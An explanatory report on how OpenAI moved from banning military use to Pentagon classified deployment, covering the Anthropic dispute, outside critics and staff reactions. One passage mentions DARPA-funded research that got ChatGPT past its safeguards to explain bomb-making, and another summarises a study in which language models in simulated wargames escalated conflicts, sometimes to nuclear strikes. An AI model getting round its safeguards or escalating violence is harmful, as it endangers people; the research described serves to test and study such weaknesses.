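# How OpenAI's Staff and the Public Reacted to Its Military and Government Work

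## How OpenAI went from banning military use to working on classified networks

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and its 2018 Charter declared that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Until January 2024, the company barred customers from using its models for military purposes. By the end of February 2026, it had agreed to run them on the classified networks of the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense. (The Trump administration calls it the Department of War, which is why that name appears in titles and quotations.) Reactions to the reversal varied among employees, former employees, outside experts, users and the wider public.

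### From the ban to GenAI.mil

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI rewrote its published usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, and removed the ban on "military and warfare" use. The Intercept reported the change two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI kept a rule against developing or using weapons. It told The Intercept that it wanted to pursue some national-security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

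For most of 2024, OpenAI went through other firms to reach the military. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) described a partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private companies. It also described an August arrangement in which Microsoft and the data-analysis firm Palantir offered services built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to defence and intelligence agencies in classified settings. An OpenAI model was therefore on offer for classified work well before 2026, although OpenAI's own agreement to supply classified networks came later.

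On 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defences against drones. The companies planned to train OpenAI models on Anduril's data about drone threats so that the systems could detect and respond to attacks in real time, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Stopping drone attacks is among the most defensive kinds of military work, but it is still combat. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the partnership OpenAI's most significant push yet into defence.

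In June 2025, OpenAI won a direct Pentagon contract to build prototypes. The often-cited $200 million is the contract's ceiling, and the Pentagon committed only $1.9 million at the start, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. OpenAI (2025) said the prototypes were for cyber defence and administrative operations, such as helping service members get health care and making sense of purchasing data, all within its usage policy, while GovCon Wire said they were for national-security problems in "warfighting and enterprise areas". The Pentagon also gave contracts to Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

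OpenAI next agreed to provide ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house platform for AI tools. Its announcement, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), dated 9 February, promised a custom version for unclassified work such as summarising policy documents and drafting procurement papers. In *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Albergotti (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the matter, that the company spent months deliberating over whether employees would accept the deployment. OpenAI agreed to the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" but kept the model's standard guardrails, so ChatGPT could still refuse some requests.

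ChatGPT's addition to GenAI.mil was announced in February. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that it did not go live there until 31 August 2026, after months of security testing. Troops may have had ChatGPT on other unclassified systems before then, but some coverage from February gives the impression that they already had it on GenAI.mil.

### The dispute with Anthropic

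OpenAI's move onto classified networks came out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic's Claude models were already running on classified networks. The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where the judge set out the uncontested facts.

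In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful purposes" standard (also worded as "all lawful uses" or "any lawful use"). Such a clause lets the government use a system for anything the law permits, unless the contract names an exception. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare.

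In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example of a lawful use of AI that worried him. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Nobody could do much with most of that data by hand, but a capable model could assemble it into a picture of any person's life, at enormous scale. That would be legal, so an "all lawful purposes" clause with no exceptions would allow it.

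He objected to autonomous weapons on different grounds, arguing that current models are too unreliable to run them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. He did not call the weapons wrong in principle, and he granted that weapons which choose and attack targets with no human involved "may prove critical" to national defence.

The Pentagon replied mainly that a private company should not dictate how the government may use AI for national security. *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reports that defense officials took this position while telling Axios they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or rushing autonomous weapons into use. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had ordered "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so exempting Anthropic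 would have meant making an exception to his own policy. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to the District Court's order, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over his department.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, also raised a practical worry. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. If a commander had to phone a supplier during an operation, that would be a serious defect in the product. Anthropic denied wanting any such role, and the judge found no evidence that it had sought anything beyond its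 usage limits. She also found that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it.

The appeals judges who later sided with the Pentagon did not think this settled the matter. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot rely forever on systems "trapped in amber", a phrase quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

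Apart from the many insults, the two sides disagreed about what to do when the law lags behind a technology. The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits and a supplier should not add its own. Anthropic held that a supplier may refuse to sell its technology for uses it thinks are dangerous, and that the customer can then go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

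Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a government finding that a supplier endangers security, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the Thursday, pointing out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was much narrower. Anthropic read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department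 of War* (2026).

On 27 August 2026 the District Court ruled that this designation was unlawful, partly because it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a second designation, made under a broader 2018 law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

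### OpenAI's deal, hours later

OpenAI was negotiating with the Pentagon while Anthropic was refusing its terms. On Thursday evening Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a memo to staff, obtained by Axios, that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits and that the dispute now concerned the whole industry. He said he would see whether the Pentagon would accept a classified deployment on terms that fitted OpenAI's principles. On Friday afternoon, just after Trump's order, he told a meeting of all staff that a deal was taking shape. He announced the deal on X a few hours later, as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added further language on domestic surveillance.

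OpenAI explained its decision in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said it had stayed out of classified work earlier because its safeguards were not ready, and that it now wanted to calm relations between the government and the AI companies. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms and had told the government that Anthropic should not get the designation. These claims may all be true, but OpenAI signed on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, and much of the reaction focused on that timing.

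OpenAI named three red lines, or uses it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Its example of the last is a "social credit" system, in which software scores citizens and the state treats them according to their scores. But the contract also lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had turned down. OpenAI argues that the red lines still hold, relying heavily on two technical arrangements.

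The first is what OpenAI calls its safety stack, the technical, policy and human checks between a model and its use. One check is a classifier, a program that sorts requests or answers and can flag, for example, an attempt to track an American citizen. Altman told staff that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do a task it had refused.

The other arrangement is cloud-only deployment, in which the models run on remote servers and users, such as intelligence analysts, reach them over a network. Edge deployment would put the model on a device in the field, such as a drone that has to keep working when it loses its connection. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment, and that a cloud-only contract therefore rules them out.

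The Pentagon accepted red lines from OpenAI on the day it punished Anthropic for nearly the same ones, and the contract may be part of the reason. Anthropic wanted its two exceptions written in as limits on lawful use, whereas OpenAI accepted the lawful-use standard and relied more on controls that it runs itself. Personal relations probably mattered as well. According to Goldman's source, one of OpenAI's national-security officials told the all-hands meeting that Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly through his blog posts. The judge in California, who had access to the emails, also concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

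The switch is mostly complete. In September 2026, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that military users of Maven, a Palantir system, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He is not a neutral judge, but his remarks show that OpenAI's models are being used in a system for military operations.

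### The evidence about the reaction

It is harder to establish how people reacted than what happened. Much of what is known about OpenAI's staff comes from leaks, and the people who leak documents choose which ones to release. Goldman's account of the all-hands meeting rests on one person who was there and a written summary. That is decent evidence of what Altman said, but it doesn't reliably show what the staff at the meeting thought. A leaked document can also give a misleading impression of its writer's views. In an internal memo that reached the press on 4 March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". A day later he apologised for the tone and said the memo did not reflect his considered views.

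Signatures are firmer evidence of staff opinion because anyone can count them. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter backing Anthropic's stand on 26 February, and a group of them filed a court brief supporting Anthropic on 13 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. But signatures don't show what the other employees thought. Some may have agreed with the letter but feared for their jobs. Others favoured the military work. Albergotti's source described OpenAI employees who wanted the Pentagon to have ChatGPT so that xAI's Grok would not gain an advantage.

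Resigning is a bigger step than signing a statement, but a resignation may reveal little about someone's motives, because people leave for several reasons at once and seldom list them all. Many senior people left OpenAI in 2024, the year it dropped its ban on military use, and Lazzaro concluded that there was "no telling" whether military work had anything to do with it. Most of them had offered only stock phrases about new opportunities.

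App data, such as download and deletion counts, show what users did, not just what they said. A jump in deletions over a weekend is good evidence that users were angry that weekend, but it doesn't show whether they came back a month later.

Much of the argument is about what OpenAI agreed to, but the contracts, which should be the best evidence, are partly secret. OpenAI published only what it called "the relevant language" of the 2026 Pentagon agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether other clauses qualify the published ones.

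## The January 2024 removal of the military ban and the response to it

OpenAI used to bar customers from anything likely to physically hurt people, and it listed "military and warfare" and "weapons development" as examples. On 10 January 2024 it replaced this with a general rule against using the service "to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* includes screenshots of both versions.

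| Subject | Before 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Banned, as "military and warfare" | No mention |
| Weapons | Banned, as "weapons development" | Banned, as "develop or use weapons" |
| Harm | Banned, as activity with a "high risk of physical harm" | Banned, as using the service "to harm yourself or others" |

The new policy's rule on weapons was slightly broader than the old one because it covered using weapons as well as developing them. But the new policy had no rule specifically for the many other things armed forces do.

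### What the new wording allowed

OpenAI's old policy left it unclear whether an Army office could use ChatGPT to fill in purchase orders. Read literally, the ban on "military and warfare" uses ruled this out because the customer was an army. But the ban appeared under a heading about physical harm, so it could also be read as allowing harmless paperwork. When The Intercept looked through the custom chatbots on offer from OpenAI, it found signs that US military personnel were already using them to speed up paperwork. The new policy clearly allows this kind of use.

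In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets maps and satellite images for the Pentagon and the spy agencies, told a conference that he expected tools like ChatGPT to notice things his human analysts might miss. OpenAI's old policy seemed to forbid this kind of intelligence analysis both as military use and as "high risk government decision-making", according to The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023). OpenAI would not confirm this, and when asked how the company would enforce its rules in this case, a spokesperson replied with a link to the rules.

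The Information thought the change would let the military use OpenAI's models to help analysts interpret data, among other jobs. OpenAI told reporters that it still barred "communications surveillance", so sifting through intercepted phone calls would presumably break the rules while studying satellite photographs would not. But analysis often leads to an attack. Semafor pointed to Ukraine, where software sorts through large amounts of data and alerts artillery crews to nearby Russian targets, so that they can fire much faster. The same analysis could therefore be harmless or part of an attack depending on how somebody uses it a few minutes later, and OpenAI would often have no way of knowing which.

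The deleted words mattered most for targeting software, which the old policy plainly excluded. The new policy presumably still forbids a program that guides a missile to a target, since that is part of using a weapon. But much of the software involved in targeting is less directly connected to a weapon. A battle management system, for example, gives commanders a picture of the fighting and helps them coordinate artillery, airstrikes and troop movements, and it is unclear whether such a system counts as a weapon.

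The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) revealed that Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had suggested using OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to make pictures for training battle management systems. Microsoft made the suggestion at a Pentagon training seminar in October 2023. Its slides gave no details, but the idea was probably to train the software on many fake aerial images, of tank columns or landing strips, so that it got better at recognising real ones. Microsoft said it had pitched the idea but not acted on it. OpenAI said it had no part in the pitch and pointed to its bans on weapons and injury, but didn't say whether they covered pictures for a battle management system.

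Brianna Rosen, an Oxford fellow who had worked on the National Security Council under Obama, told The Intercept that nobody can build a battle management system without contributing, at least indirectly, to civilian harm. If indirect harm counts, OpenAI's rule against harming others prohibits battle management, along with much of the intelligence work that most readers thought OpenAI had just permitted. If only direct harm counts, the rule allows both. The new policy doesn't specify which reading is correct, and OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix declined to answer when The Intercept asked whether the harm rule covered all military use.

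### How OpenAI explained it

OpenAI did not announce that it had dropped the ban. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the January 2024 revision as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". Open Terms Archive tracks changes to companies' terms, but its piece on the revision, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), did not mention the military. It described the revision as a re-sorting of existing rules with some new ones for custom chatbots. The change went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept reported it on Friday 12 January.

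Felix first said that OpenAI wanted "universal principles" that were easy to remember and grasp, such as "Don't harm others," because ordinary people could now build their own chatbots on its models. In a later email, he also cited national security, specifically the cybersecurity work with DARPA.

On 16 January, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, gave a fuller account at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported that OpenAI was helping with DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build software that automatically finds and fixes security flaws, and had held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping with the contest. Makanju said the old policy had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and that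 many people thought it ruled out projects OpenAI considered worthwhile. Altman took part in the interview, but Bloomberg quoted him only on elections.

That same day OpenAI gave The Washington Times (2024) a somewhat different reason, saying it had been "not clear" whether the old policy allowed the DARPA work. This does not fit well with Makanju's version, because the complaint against a blanket prohibition is that it covers too much, not that it is unclear.

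Still, the claim that the old ban was unclear has some merit. Because the ban came under a heading about physical harm, it could be read narrowly enough to let the Army office do its paperwork. Another example is research funded by DARPA. In October 2023 Alvaro Velasquez, a programme manager there, said that he had funded research which got past ChatGPT's safeguards and made it explain how to build a bomb. The Pentagon had paid for experiments with an OpenAI product while the ban was in force. But the researchers were looking for weaknesses, which is far from warfare, and it would be odd to forbid that work under a heading about physical harm.

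The case for deleting the ban is weaker. If OpenAI's worry was defensive cybersecurity, it could have kept the words "military and warfare" and added an exception. Its current policy is closer to that approach, barring customers from using the models for national-security purposes "without our review and approval". In 2024, OpenAI instead removed the only words that explicitly covered armed forces, and its spokesperson then couldn't or wouldn't say how far the remaining rules applied to them. The change made the policy less clear for military customers. OpenAI probably did want to tidy up its rules, but Makanju's explanation accounts for this edit much better than Felix's.

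### Three critics

The Intercept asked outside experts to compare the two versions. Three of them made separate arguments, and these hold up to different degrees.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. She argued that OpenAI had replaced a rule about safety with one about legality. The old policy banned any use for warfare, while the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law. Much of what happens in war is lawful, so a customer could obey the law and still do what the old rule forbade.

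Khlaaf's point goes too far as a reading of the January 2024 text. OpenAI kept its bans on weapons and on injuring people, and Felix said that they applied to the military as well. An air force that used ChatGPT to carry out a legal bombing would still have broken the rules. Khlaaf's point was more accurate as a forecast. Two years later, Albergotti reported, OpenAI accepted an "all lawful uses" standard for GenAI.mil. That standard made legality the main test, although the model kept its guardrails.

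She also argued that language models make things up, carry biases and are too inaccurate for war, so using them there "can only lead to" imprecise operations and more civilian deaths. An experiment published the same month gives this some support. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries, all run by the same model, dealing with one another over 14 days. Each day, a country could choose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, including two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. All five sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. In rare cases, a model used nuclear weapons.

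But Rivera and colleagues warned that their results probably depended on the wording of their instructions. They were also testing models that acted with no human in charge, which OpenAI had not proposed. Mistakes by a bug-fixing program are a nuisance, but a programmer can check its work. The Pentagon seemed to share some of Khlaaf's doubts. Its deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had said in November 2023 that most available systems "aren't yet technically mature enough" to meet its ethical principles. The reliability argument is therefore a good reason not to use the models of 2024 to choose targets, but it is a poor objection to using them for paperwork, and it weakens as models improve.

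In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) later made an argument that does not depend on models making errors. They pointed out that companies train commercial models partly on personal information, which they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. A military can use a model built from such data to find and track people, and a more accurate model would do it better. Enemies can query the same commercial models and, with the right attacks, recover some of the training data. Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that it may be necessary to keep commercial models out of military systems altogether. This goes much further than restoring the deleted words, because it would apply even if every use were defensive. Armed forces would have to do without the most capable general-purpose models or build their own.

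Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, criticized the distinction between weapons and other military work. She suspected that OpenAI had moved from "military and warfare" to "weapons" so that it could support military operations while truthfully saying that it made no weapons. She thought this would be "disingenuous" because a weapon is only one part of a larger system that includes command and control.

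This argument is persuasive about battle management, and Suchman returned to it when she learned of Microsoft's pitch. She called it a "spurious distinction" to say that OpenAI would only be supplying training pictures while others did the fighting, since the pictures would still contribute to preparing for war. But almost anything contributes to preparing for war if one follows the chain far enough. Soldiers need food, payroll and dentists. If providing these counts as weapons work, OpenAI would have to refuse to help the Pentagon with health care, and a baker who sells bread to an army base would be an arms supplier. Most people think suppliers bear less responsibility the further their work is from the fighting. Suchman's argument shows that the line around "weapons" is in the wrong place, but it doesn't establish where a better line would go. The old policy avoided the problem by excluding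 the whole military, which was crude but easy to apply.

Sarah Myers West objected that the new wording was vague and did not make clear how OpenAI would enforce it. Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. She also said the timing was notable, given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza.

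OpenAI could fairly answer that enforcement was no better before. Myers West had made the same point in 2023, when the company refused to discuss Chudoba's plans. She told The Intercept that the episode showed "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves". But even an unenforced ban has some value if it is clear, because outsiders can hold the company to it. In 2023, reporters could ask OpenAI why an intelligence agency was planning to use ChatGPT, and the company's silence was embarrassing. Suchman remarked at the time that companies' ethics guidelines can later cause them trouble. After the January 2024 change, critics had less in OpenAI's policy to hold it to.

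The Gaza comparison was loose when Myers West made it. *Mind the Gap*, which she co-wrote, acknowledges that the best-known Israeli targeting systems, such as Lavender and Gospel, are not general-purpose models like OpenAI's, and treats them as a precedent for what could happen. Later evidence brought the comparison closer. The Associated Press found, in an investigation carried by Fortune (2025), that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The size of that increase is hard to judge without the starting level, and the figure does not show how much of the use involved choosing targets.

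### The Pentagon's access through Microsoft

Myers West and Suchman both pointed to Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's software and is a major defence contractor. Microsoft's dual role created a large gap in the ban in 2023. That June, it opened its Azure OpenAI service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, to US government customers. The Pentagon already used Microsoft's government cloud. Microsoft suggested using the models to answer research questions, write code and summarise field reports, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023).

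The Defense Technical Information Center, a part of the Pentagon that stores the results of government-funded research, confirmed to DefenseScoop that it planned to experiment with GPT-4. A spokesperson said it was still "in the discovery phase". *AI models will soon be trained with data* reported the plan that summer, seven months before OpenAI lifted its military ban.

In March 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced its classified deal, WIRED cited unnamed sources in reporting that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Azure in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the government that year, under Microsoft's terms, and said it was not approved for top-secret work until 2025. He would not say when the Pentagon gained access.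 The 2023 reports make WIRED's account quite believable, but they describe planned experiments at a research archive, and nobody has published a list of what the Pentagon then did.

This may not have broken OpenAI's rules. Microsoft's position, which it also gave to The Intercept in 2024, is that customers who get the models from Microsoft are subject to Microsoft's policies. Microsoft held a broad commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, so it may well be right. In that case, the ban never covered one of the most obvious ways for the Pentagon to get the models. OpenAI told The Intercept in April 2024 that it had sold no tools to the Defense Department, which could be true even though its largest investor had been offering the department the same technology for most of a year.

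The January 2024 deletion changed less in practice than the headlines suggested, since the Pentagon already had a way around the ban. But that gap also makes the critics' doubts about enforcement look well founded, and because OpenAI had apparently tolerated such a large one, it is hard to argue that the company gave up the ban with great reluctance.

### Why so little came from the staff

OpenAI's employees were apparently also unsure whether the ban applied to what Microsoft sold through Azure. WIRED reported confusion over this in 2023, and employees noticed Pentagon officials visiting the San Francisco office, according to a summary in The Hans India's *Pentagon May Have Accessed OpenAI Models via Microsoft Azure*. When OpenAI dropped the ban in January 2024, some employees learned about it from the press. Executives later discussed the change at an all-hands meeting.

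Little else is known about the staff's reaction. As far as is known, employees wrote no open letter about the deletion, and nobody publicly resigned over it.

One likely reason is that there was little to protest against. Workers elsewhere in the industry had usually objected to a particular contract. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego, Microsoft employees had opposed a $480 million deal to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets, and more than 1,500 Amazon and Google workers had signed a letter against a $1.2 billion contract with Israel. In January 2024 OpenAI's staff could object only to a reworded web page, a contest to fix software bugs, and some talks about helping suicidal veterans, and the ban on weapons remained. Even employees who strongly opposed military work might have waited for a more serious step before objecting.

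Semafor wrote that opposition to the Pentagon in Silicon Valley had peaked with the Google protest of 2018, and that China's rise and the war in Ukraine had since won many people over to defence work. Some of OpenAI's employees presumably supported such work too. Others may have been tired of conflict, because the board had fired Altman and taken him back only two months earlier. The Information had warned that the new policy might restart the argument over AI safety that contributed to his firing. If it did, the argument did not become public.

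It may well have done so. OpenAI's internal messages from that month are not public, nor is any record of what employees asked at the all-hands meeting or how executives answered. Nobody polled the staff. Their public silence could mean that they approved, that they didn't care, or that they argued furiously and no one leaked it, although someone did leak the internal discussion of the Anduril partnership eleven months later. WIRED's account also appeared more than two years after the event, in the week when OpenAI's classified deal was being heavily criticized. People who disliked that deal had more reason than before to remember being surprised in 2024, while people who hadn't cared at the time had little reason to contact a reporter.

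## What leaked messages and staff meetings show

According to Futurism's *Lethal Tech*, WIRED's sources at OpenAI said that employees had disliked the end of the military ban in January 2024 but had never openly protested it. On 4 December 2024, OpenAI announced its partnership with the weapons maker Anduril, and employees began arguing about it that day on the company's internal forums. The Washington Post saw the messages.

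### The Anduril messages

Employees doubted that OpenAI could limit the work to defence against drones. They asked what would stop someone from using the technology against crewed aircraft or for other military purposes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which draws on the Post's reporting. They also asked for more transparency. One employee accused the company of playing down what it means to work with a weapons maker, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation.

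The question about crewed aircraft is a good one because even someone who supports the military could ask it. Someone defending a base against a helicopter has to spot it, judge whether it is hostile and choose a response, much as with a drone. A model trained on drones might do this badly, but training it on new data could probably fix that. The limit to drones rests mostly on an agreement between two companies, and OpenAI's staff had seen the company remove its ban on military use from a web page eleven months earlier. But shooting down a crewed aircraft that is attacking a base is also defence, so the employees had shown that the work could extend beyond drones, not that it would lead to anything wrong.

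OpenAI's leaders quickly replied that the collaboration with Anduril covered only defensive systems, which may have been an accurate description of the contract. But Anduril also develops autonomous drones that can carry out lethal attacks, so management was asking employees to trust that another company would keep the two product lines separate.

Executives also argued that democratically elected governments need advanced technology because authoritarian states will pursue military AI whatever OpenAI does. Some employees answered that the United States arms authoritarian allies too. That does not refute most of the executives' argument, because if hostile states are going to have AI-guided drones anyway, American troops are better off with a way to stop them. The employees' point does matter for exports, though, because the partnership was also supposed to help allied forces.

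According to WIRED, a few dozen employees joined a channel about the partnership on Slack, a workplace messaging app. Palazzolo, in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, describes a company of 3,000 people who use Slack constantly. A few dozen people would be one or two per cent of that workforce, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI's headcount has changed over the years. Joining the channel also didn't necessarily mean objecting to the partnership. Some staff wrote in support of it, some thought the company was being careful, and others may have joined only to follow the argument.

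The Anduril leak is good evidence of what worried some OpenAI staff, including at least one person who was concerned about crewed aircraft. But even a larger leak couldn't show what share of the staff agreed, because people who post on an internal forum probably feel more strongly than people who don't, and leakers are selective.

### The week of the classified deal

Much more came out in 2026, most of it written or spoken by Altman. AInauten's *Altman told staff he tried to "save" Anthropic in Pentagon clash* reports that Axios saw Slack messages he sent to staff between 24 February and 2 March. He told them he was trying to "save" Anthropic, and found it strange to work so hard for a rival whose chief executive had, in his view, spent years trying to destroy OpenAI. An extract in Briefly's *Altman told staff he tried to "save" Anthropic in Pentagon clash* shows that he also thought it might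 be a good time for OpenAI to reach its own classified deal with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks with Anthropic.

In his memo of Thursday 26 February, Altman said he wanted a contract that would allow any use except those that were unlawful or "unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. He promised more meetings with OpenAI's safety teams "before we decide what to do" and an all-hands meeting as soon as possible. He also warned that his choice might not "look good" in the short term, Axios reported.

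At the all-hands meeting on Friday, a few hours before the announcement, staff heard that foreign surveillance was the hardest part of the deal for the leadership. According to Goldman's source, the leaders worried that AI-driven surveillance could threaten democracy. But they accepted that governments spy on their adversaries, and repeated the claim that national-security officers "can't do their jobs" without foreign surveillance. Speakers mentioned reports that China was already using AI models to target dissidents overseas, which could be taken as a reason to help American spies keep up or as a warning about what such tools do to people.

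OpenAI's red line covers only domestic surveillance, so it doesn't protect people outside the United States, who are most of the world's population. Judging by this part of the meeting, the leaders knew this, were uncomfortable with it and went ahead anyway.

By Monday 2 March Altman was apologising in an internal memo, which he also posted on X. He wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to get the deal out on Friday. He said the company had been trying to calm things down, but that "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the memo, including the new contract language on domestic surveillance that he announced in it.

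Employees were first able to question Altman about the signed deal at another all-hands meeting, on Tuesday 3 March. He called the rush a "mistake", according to Gold's CNN report, *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*. He described the backlash as "really painful" and spoke of "extremely difficult brand consequences", but defended the contract, according to TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman defends Pentagon deal internally, calls backlash 'really painful'* (2026).

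Altman then told staff that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise on where its technology could be applied, but did not want the company's opinion on whether a particular military action was a good idea. NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* quotes him as saying, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said staff might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but they "don't get to weigh in on that". The United States had begun striking Iran within hours of the breakdown between Anthropic and the Pentagon, according to an ABC News report carried in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

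These remarks sound worse than they are, since hardly anyone thinks a software supplier should approve airstrikes. But they do show the limits of OpenAI's red lines, which rule out certain kinds of use, such as directing autonomous weapons, and don't restrict which wars the models may help to fight. Safeguards that work can give some comfort to an employee who is worried about mass surveillance, but even perfect ones don't address the concerns of an employee who thinks the war itself is unjust.

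Altman's main defence was that a worse company would do the work if OpenAI didn't. He said at least one other company, which he suggested would be Elon Musk's xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want," according to Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman warns Elon Musk’s xAI could tell the Pentagon*. He also hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would put up with its safety stack even if it "annoys them", as Gold reports.

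These two arguments are in tension. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms by then, but Axios reported that its model, Grok, was not seen as a wholesale replacement for Claude. If that's right, the Pentagon badly needed a model as good as OpenAI's. This supports Altman's second argument, because a supplier the Pentagon needs can insist on safeguards, but it weakens his first, because a company with that much bargaining power could have held out for firmer limits without handing the work to xAI. Still, he could not be sure how long Grok would stay behind, or how much the Pentagon would sacrifice to avoid giving in.

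The accounts of that week rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Date (2026) | What came out | Who reported it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February to 2 March | Altman's Slack messages | Axios | The messages |
| 26 February | Altman's memo on red lines | The Wall Street Journal, then Axios | The memo |
| 27 February | All-hands meeting before the deal | Goldman | One person present and a written summary |
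| 2 March | Altman's memo on the rush | Altman himself, on X | The memo |
| 3 March | All-hands meeting after the deal | CNN, ABC News, CNBC and others | Unnamed sources and a partial transcript |

The Tuesday meeting is the better documented of the two. CNBC obtained a partial transcript. International Business Times UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems* quotes remarks about Iran and Venezuela from it, and these match the words that ABC's source gave. CNN, ABC and NDTV's syndicated report each relied on one unnamed person, possibly the same one, for what was said there.

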